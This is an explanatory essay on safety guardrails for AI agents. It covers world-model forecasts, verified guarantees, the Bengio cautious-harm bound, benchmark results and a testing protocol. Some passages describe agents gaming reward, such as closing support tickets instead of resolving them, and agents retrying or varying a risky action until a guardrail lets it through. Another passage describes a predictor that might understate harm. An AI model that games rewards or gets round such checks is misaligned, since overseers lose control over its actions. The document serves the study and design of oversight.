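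Reflecting on reward alone wasn't harmful in every environment. In a game where an attractive item makes the agent lose control of its movements, agents that reflected only on reward learned to avoid the item. In a text version of the racing game, an agent handles support tickets and gets more reward for closing them than for resolving them. Claude's typical hidden score there was −10 with fixed instructions, −1 after reflecting on reward and 10 with the warnings. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the agents that got no warnings read "No safety warnings" after every episode, even when they had done something dangerous, and this false reassurance may explain some of the difference.

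The warnings came from the hidden score itself, so they never missed a danger. When Gallego added false alarms to half of all harmless steps, the hidden score fell by 15 per cent on average, but by 59 per cent in the game with the absent supervisor. He didn't test missed warnings, which he expects to be worse. Warnings from a learned world model would probably miss some dangers, because the model can't flag a harm it fails to predict. Once an agent has learned from a hidden score, testers need to test it on other hazards to find out whether it has become safer in general.

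### Guarantees that hold in a model

However many trials an agent completes without breaking a safety limit, it may break the limit on the next run. A proof can establish that the limit holds on every run, but only for a model of the environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems that combine a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier. The verifier shows that the agent meets the specification in that model or puts an upper bound on the chance that it doesn't. A shield is a program that uses a model to block any action that could lead to a forbidden state, and its guarantee also holds only for that model.

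Suppose a verifier proves, in a model containing only one computer, that the file-server agent never deletes a folder that a symbolic link points to. The proof covers every possible run in the model, but it doesn't rule out the agent deleting a folder that another computer reads over the network. The proof lowers the model's harm rate in the earlier bound from 3 in a million to zero, but with d = 0.01 and 30 commands, the bound for the real server is still 26 per cent.

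*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. A common objection is that nobody can know all these effects in an open-ended environment, so the hardest part of the problem has only moved from the agent to the model. The framework partly answers this by letting the model leave out whatever the specification doesn't depend on and, where the modelers are unsure, allow for more outcomes than are really possible. For example, the model for an agent that frees disk space could treat every folder as in use unless a complete list of links and network connections shows otherwise. The proof then holds on many more servers, but the agent may free very little space.

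The answer is more convincing for some specifications than for others. If the rule is "never write outside this directory" on one isolated computer, the model can be small enough for engineers to check line by line, but nobody knows how to write the specification or the model for "do nothing that harms the company".

A program can check some of a proof's assumptions while the agent is running. Before each deletion, it could list the server's links and network connections and compare them with those in the model. If it finds one that the model lacks, the proof no longer covers the deletion, and the program can stop the agent and ask the administrator.

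## Testing guardrails that predict harm before an agent acts

A program can check the server's links against a list before each deletion, but only because an engineer knew that links matter. Developers build predictive guardrails to work more generally. A world model forecasts what a proposed action would do, and the guardrail checks that forecast against safety rules before the agent acts. In an advisory design, the agent reads the forecast and decides whether to act. In a blocking design, the guardrail stops any action whose forecast risk is too high, and the agent must propose another. The latent safety filters for robots are blocking designs. For agents that use computers, the world model is usually a large language model that writes its forecast as text.

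The main hope for predictive guardrails is that they will catch delayed harm. A guardrail that judges only a command and its immediate result would let the agent delete `backup-old`, but one that predicts effects as far ahead as the next payroll run could block the deletion.

### What the developers report

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a desktop or a browser. At each step, a language model receives the contents of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the recent steps, the current plan and the safety rules. It predicts what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including any irreversible effects. It doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider such chains of predictions unreliable. The model then lists the rules the action would break, and a fixed formula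 turns the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent gets an explanation, revises its plan and tries again.

The tests used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. OS-Harm is a set of desktop tasks, and WASP tests whether web agents follow instructions planted by an attacker. HarmonyGuard is an earlier guardrail that makes no forecasts. The numbers are percentages of tasks.

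| Guardrail | OS-Harm: obeyed the rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: obeyed the rules | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| General safety instructions | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

SafePred scored best on every measure but used nearly twice as many tokens as the unguarded agent. A language model judged whether the agent obeyed the rules. On OS-Harm, a few sentences of safety instructions, with no forecasts, improved obedience two-thirds as much as SafePred did, but the agent then completed fewer tasks.

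The evidence on delayed harm is more limited. It comes from 44 of the OS-Harm tasks, and the unguarded agent already obeyed the rules in 41 of them. With either SafePred or the general instructions, the agent obeyed the rules in all 44, but with the instructions it completed only one task. The paper gives a completion rate of 35 per cent for SafePred, but this is the rate for all 100 OS-Harm tasks. The paper's separate figures for the other 56 tasks imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, compared with 10 when unguarded.

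*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for the same guardrail. On labelled runs from four benchmarks, SafePred flagged 37, 34, 38 and 15 per cent of the unsafe runs, and on two of the benchmarks it flagged a larger share of the safe runs than of the unsafe ones. Lin and colleagues were promoting a rival guardrail, and their test counted only alarms, so SafePred got no credit for steering an agent toward a safer action. But SafePred steers the agent only after an alarm. An agent may therefore obey the rules in 99 per cent of tasks even though its guardrail misses most risks, if the agent seldom does anything risky.

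Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) introduced SafeMCP, which sits on the server that supplies an agent with tools. When the agent requests a tool call, an 8-billion-parameter model predicts the resulting state and classifies it as safe, critical or unsafe. A critical state is harmless in itself, but a single action from it could cause a catastrophe. SafeMCP blocks calls that lead to unsafe states and removes dangerous tools from the list that the agent will see next. For example, when an agent has just gained administrator rights, SafeMCP may remove the tool for switching off the firewall, so the agent opens one port instead.

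On ToolEmu, the benchmark in which a language model imitates the tools, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99 and lowered its usefulness score from 0.25 to 0.22. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 0.63 to 0.94 and usefulness fell from 0.54 to 0.42. SafeMCP was trained on simulated runs with tools from ToolEmu, so these results don't show how well it would work with unfamiliar tools.

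Wang and colleagues also tested how much learning to forecast reduced harmful behaviour. On AgentHarm, which tests how agents respond to harmful requests, the score for harmful behaviour was 0.19 with the full training. It was 0.26 without the stage that taught the model to predict the environment, and 0.36 without the final reinforcement learning, in which the model practised classifying states and choosing which tools to remove. Learning to predict helped, but less than the reinforcement learning did.

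### Advice and blocking compared

Results like these reflect both the quality of the forecasts and everything else the guardrail does. In November, Zhao, Liu and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026). They ran four acting models without forecasts, with forecasts as optional advice, and with a guardrail that checked actions and blocked risky ones. In the main comparison, the same language model both acted and made the forecasts.

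HarnessAudit, one of the two environments, consists of digital workflows with limits on which tools, records and information flows the agent may use. Its safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each violation, and its completion score gives partial credit. The other environment, IS-Bench, consists of simulated household tasks. The last column shows the percentage of those tasks that the agent finished with confirmed safety. Each cell gives the results without forecasts, with advice and with blocking, in that order.

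| Acting model | HarnessAudit safety | HarnessAudit completion | IS-Bench safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

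The paper's title fairly describes the results on household tasks, where blocking helped only Gemini. But in the digital workflows, blocking raised the safety scores of all four models by 3 to 10 points. It also clearly lowered completion for GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra.

Differences of a point or two between conditions in the table may be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that forecasts had an effect. Zhao and colleagues also tested the Qwen agent with forecasts from two other models and ran a separate baseline for each. The three baselines used the same agent without forecasts, yet their safety scores were 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8.

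In the digital workflows, blocking used 6.3 times as many tokens per task as running without forecasts. In the household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many. The increase came from making another forecast for every proposal and every revision.

Advice had less of a downside but did little to make the agents' actions safer. In the digital workflows, the agents asked for a forecast in 25 to 47 per cent of runs. They changed their next action afterwards 88 to 95 per cent of the time, but the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one was only 0 to 20 per cent. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for a forecast.

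### Why accuracy hides missed risks

Zhao and colleagues also scored the forecasts separately, on recorded runs. Seven models predicted whether the proposed action and each later action would be risky, up to the sixth action in the digital workflows and the third in the household tasks. For several models, recall (the share of risky actions they flagged) dropped sharply after the first action, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The decline was not always steady, and Qwen-AgentWorld's recall did not fall much.

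Forecasting the sixth action requires the model to predict what the agent will do as well as what will happen, so part of the decline reflects uncertainty about the agent's choices.

A guardrail can miss most risky actions and still have high accuracy, because most actions are harmless. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 commands on the file server are risky. A guardrail with a recall of 40 per cent flags 20 of them and misses 30. If its specificity is 98 per cent, it correctly passes 931 of the 950 safe commands and raises 19 false alarms. Its accuracy is 95.1 per cent (951 of 1,000), only slightly higher than the 95 per cent achieved by a program that always answers "safe".

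Choosing by accuracy can also mean choosing the worse guardrail. Suppose another guardrail flags 45 of the 50 risky commands and raises 48 false alarms, so it is right on 947 of the 1,000 commands. Its accuracy is slightly lower than that of the earlier guardrail, but it misses 5 risky commands instead of 30.

Chen and colleagues report that SafePred had an accuracy of 90.6 per cent on individual steps and a false positive rate of 4.5 per cent, but they do not report recall. The recall implied by these figures depends on the share of steps that were unsafe. It would be about 47 per cent if 10 per cent of the steps were unsafe, and about 79 per cent if 30 per cent were.

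False alarms also add up over a run. If a guardrail has a specificity of 98 per cent and its errors are independent, a run of 30 safe commands has a 45 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. DreamGuard, the guardrail from Lin and colleagues, sets its threshold for whole runs. It records the highest risk score in each of a set of safe runs, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those scores exceed it, as in conformal prediction. On new runs from the same benchmark, it raised an alarm in 3.7 per cent of safe runs. On AgentDojo, the same threshold raised an alarm in 29.4 per cent, so a company would have to reset the threshold using runs from its own server.

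### Replacing the forecasts

The most informative experiment in the November study kept the blocking guardrail but changed its input. In one version, Zhao and colleagues reversed every forecast, so the guardrail blocked actions the model predicted were safe and allowed those it predicted were risky. In another, they executed each proposed action in a separate sandbox and gave the guardrail the real result, much like an oracle ablation for a planner. They did this only in HarnessAudit, mainly with Qwen, and report two other models in an appendix. Each cell gives the safety score followed by the completion score.

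| Source of the guardrail's verdicts | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Learned forecasts | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecasts | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox execution | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

All three agents had their highest safety scores with the forecasts reversed. The model predicts that most proposed actions are safe, so the reversed guardrail blocks nearly all of them. The agents then break few rules because they do almost nothing, as their completion scores show.

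The earlier example with 1,000 commands shows how this works, if the agent simply skips whatever the guardrail blocks:

| Guardrail | Commands allowed | Risky commands allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 |
| Recall 40%, specificity 98% | 961 | 30 |
| The same guardrail, reversed | 39 | 20 |

Reversing the guardrail reduces the number of risky commands it allows from 30 to 20, but raises the share of allowed commands that are risky from 3 per cent to more than half. A safety score that counts violations improves, so a high score is no evidence that a guardrail's forecasts were good unless the agent also got its work done.

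Replacing learned forecasts with real sandbox results had different effects across models. For Gemini, it raised the safety score by 10 points and completion slightly, so forecast errors had probably been limiting the guardrail. For Qwen and GLM, it made no detectable difference to safety. Readers who see only the Qwen results in the main text could miss that better forecasts can help. Three models and one benchmark are too few to show which pattern is more common.

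Qwen's agent still broke rules with the sandbox in place because correctly judging one action doesn't make the whole run safe. The sandbox tests the proposed action in the current state against the available checks. Suppose the file-server agent starts by copying a large folder, which fills the disk. The sandbox correctly reports that the copy damaged no files. But payroll now has no room to save its files, and the agent may delete files that someone needs if it tries to make room.

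Agents can also act unsafely after a correct warning. In one household task, the agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked this and recommended switching off the strip. The strip had no switch in the simulator, so the agent proposed pouring again. The strip was still live, but the model now put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The guardrail allowed the action, and the agent failed the safety check.

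That case illustrates a general weakness of letting an agent revise its command until the guardrail accepts it. If a guardrail has a 40 per cent chance of catching a risky command, and its errors are independent across attempts, an agent that proposes the command up to three times gets it through 94 per cent of the time. Varying the command has a similar effect, because the version that passes is likely to be one whose risk the model underestimates.

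In four more tests, Zhao and colleagues removed the forecast's explanation, damaged it, or replaced it with unrelated text or filler. All four versions kept the model's original verdict on whether the action was risky, and the guardrail still used that verdict to block actions. With unrelated text, Qwen's safety score rose to 88.6 and its completion score fell to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist when the predictions are corrupted, but these tests show this only for the explanations. The result suggests that Qwen's safety score didn't depend on the explanations, but it doesn't show how much the score depended on the verdicts. Gemini did worse on both scores when its explanations were missing, unrelated or damaged, so it seems to have used them to some extent.

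### Agents that ignore or misread good forecasts

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from forecasts that are always correct. Nine models were given an optional simulator for two puzzle games, indoor navigation, and robot manipulation. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so an agent could try an action and see its true result before deciding whether to take it.

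Average success fell for six of the nine models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. It rose by 1 or 2 points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and stayed the same for the smallest Qwen model. The largest gain was on FrozenLake, a game in which one wrong step drops the player through a hole in the ice. GPT-5's success rate there rose from 77 to 89 per cent.

How often agents used the simulator varied widely and had little to do with how much it helped them. Llama 4 Maverick used it in more than 99 per cent of episodes and lost 8 points, while GPT-4o used it in 18 per cent. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered success further. Episodes with more simulator calls also tended to have worse outcomes, although hard episodes could cause both the extra calls and the failures.

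Qian and colleagues found that agents often simulated one favoured plan to confirm it, instead of comparing several. Others replanned after each simulation without making progress. The researchers suggest training agents to use simulators and, as a small first step, fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 531 successful episodes. Its success rate on FrozenLake rose from 45 to 48 per cent, but it showed little sign of improvement on an unfamiliar task.

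Most of these models were from 2024 and 2025, and the study measured task success rather than safety. But similar behaviour appears in the digital workflows of the November study, which used newer models. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The forecast put the risk at zero. The agent took this as approval and filed the report, and the evaluator recorded an access violation.

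### A bound on harm across several hypotheses

Each of these guardrails depends on a single forecast, which may be wrong even when its stated confidence is high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping several hypotheses about how the world works and blocking an action if any plausible one predicts too much harm. The "oracle" in the title is a reasoner that assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them as data arrive. Unlike a ground-truth oracle, such as a sandbox or a game engine, it can be wrong.

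Suppose the file-server records leave three hypotheses about `backup-old`:

| Hypothesis | Probability, given the records | Chance that deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the folder | 0.90 | 0% |
| Someone in accounts opens it now and then | 0.08 | 20% |
| The payroll program reads it through a link | 0.02 | 100% |

The average chance of harm is 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 100 = 3.6 per cent. With a limit of 5 per cent, a guardrail that uses the average allows the deletion.

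The cautious guardrail ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable. If w<sub>n</sub> is the probability of hypothesis n, it keeps those for which

w<sub>n</sub> ≥ α(w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>)

and uses the highest chance of harm among them. With α = 0.05, the second hypothesis stays, because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98. The third drops out, because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. The estimate is then 20 per cent, and the guardrail blocks the deletion.

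Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds this estimate at any point in the agent's use, as long as α is smaller than δ times the probability that the true hypothesis had before any data came in. If the three hypotheses started out equally probable, the guarantee for the example works out as follows:

| α | Hypotheses kept | Estimated chance of harm | Probability that the bound holds throughout |
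|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | First only | 0% | about 70% |
| 0.05 | First two | 20% | about 85% |
| 0.01 | All three | 100% | about 97% |

If payroll uses the folder, the estimates in the first two rows are too low. The last column allows for failures like these. A smaller α gives a stronger guarantee but lets less likely hypotheses stop the agent.

The paper also has a simpler rule for data that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its chance of harm, then takes the chance of harm under the hypothesis with the largest product as the estimate. Here that is the payroll hypothesis (0.02 compared with 0.016), so the estimate is 100 per cent. This bound is certain to hold with enough data, but the theorem doesn't establish how much is enough. An agent's data are also rarely independent, since its past actions determine what it sees next.

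Both results assume that the true hypothesis starts on the list with a probability above zero. If no hypothesis on the list accounts for symbolic links, the deletion may look safe under all of them, and taking the highest harm estimate doesn't help. The guarantee also requires data that carry information about harm and correct probabilities for the hypotheses, which are very hard to compute for a system as large as a real server.

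Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a small game with ten slot machines. Each pull earns the agent a reward, but a reward above a certain level makes the machine explode and ends the game. The reward rule is one of 1,024 possibilities. For comparison, they also tested a guardrail that knew the true rule. Over 10,000 games per setting, small values of α prevented most explosions by blocking nearly every pull, so the agent earned little. With moderate values, the cautious guardrail did about as well as one that used the average, sometimes slightly better or worse. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious bound, but it did not test the situation in which a guardrail most needs caution, because there were only 1,024 possible rules and the true one was always among them.

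Even the guardrail that used the ground truth allowed many explosions when the limit on the risk of an explosion was 10 per cent per pull. If every pull carries that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93 per cent, so the limit for a single action has to be much stricter than the limit for a whole run.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the idea to AI systems in general and proposes a guardrail that can also block an action if harm is plausible under any reasonable reading of the safety goals. For the file server, "don't remove anything that somebody still needs" might or might not cover the logs from 2019, so such a guardrail would stop the agent from deleting them until someone settled the question.

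In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address a different danger, that a powerful predictor might systematically understate harm because training has given it goals of its own. They propose never rewarding the predictor in training for what happens after it makes a prediction, and argue that this makes a dangerous predictor unlikely to emerge. Their guarantee is relative to the best conclusions from the available data, not to the truth, so it doesn't cover honest mistakes due to missing data, such as overlooking the link to `backup-old`.

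### A protocol for testing a predictive guardrail

A test on the file server could use 100 tasks, each from a fresh snapshot, and include the payroll program and a clock that testers can move forward to the end of the month. The same agent would do all the tasks under five conditions:

1. **No guardrail.** This shows how much harm there is to prevent.
2. **Safety instructions only.** The agent reads the rules but gets no forecasts.
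3. **The guardrail as designed.**
4. **Scrambled forecasts.** The guardrail blocks the same share of commands as in condition 3 but picks them at random, and the agent reads explanations that belong to other commands.
5. **True forecasts.** The sandbox executes each proposed command, moves the clock forward, and reports what broke.

If the designed guardrail does no better than the scrambled one, any safety gain comes from blocking commands, not from the forecasts. This comparison is fairer than reversing the forecasts because both guardrails block the same share of commands, whereas reversal blocks far more. As in an oracle ablation, if replacing the world model's forecasts with true ones helps a lot, the world model's errors are probably limiting the guardrail. If it helps little, testers should examine the safety rules and how the agent responds to warnings.

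Testers should measure recall on runs without a guardrail, because a guardrail changes what the agent does next. They label each risky command and check whether the model would have flagged it at the time, and whether it would have 5, 10 or 20 commands earlier. If recall is 40 per cent, measuring it on 100 risky commands gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If 5 per cent of commands are risky, collecting those 100 takes about 2,000 commands, or 67 runs of 30 commands each. Testers also need to measure the share of safe runs with at least one false alarm.

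For each condition, the main result is the share of tasks that the agent completed without doing harm, since neither a reckless agent nor an idle one can score well on it. The harm rate should be reported alongside it, because the main result counts an agent that breaks payroll and one that gives up as the same kind of failure. The report should also give the tokens and time used per task, including those spent on rejected proposals, and the number of attempts the agent had before each risky command got past the guardrail.
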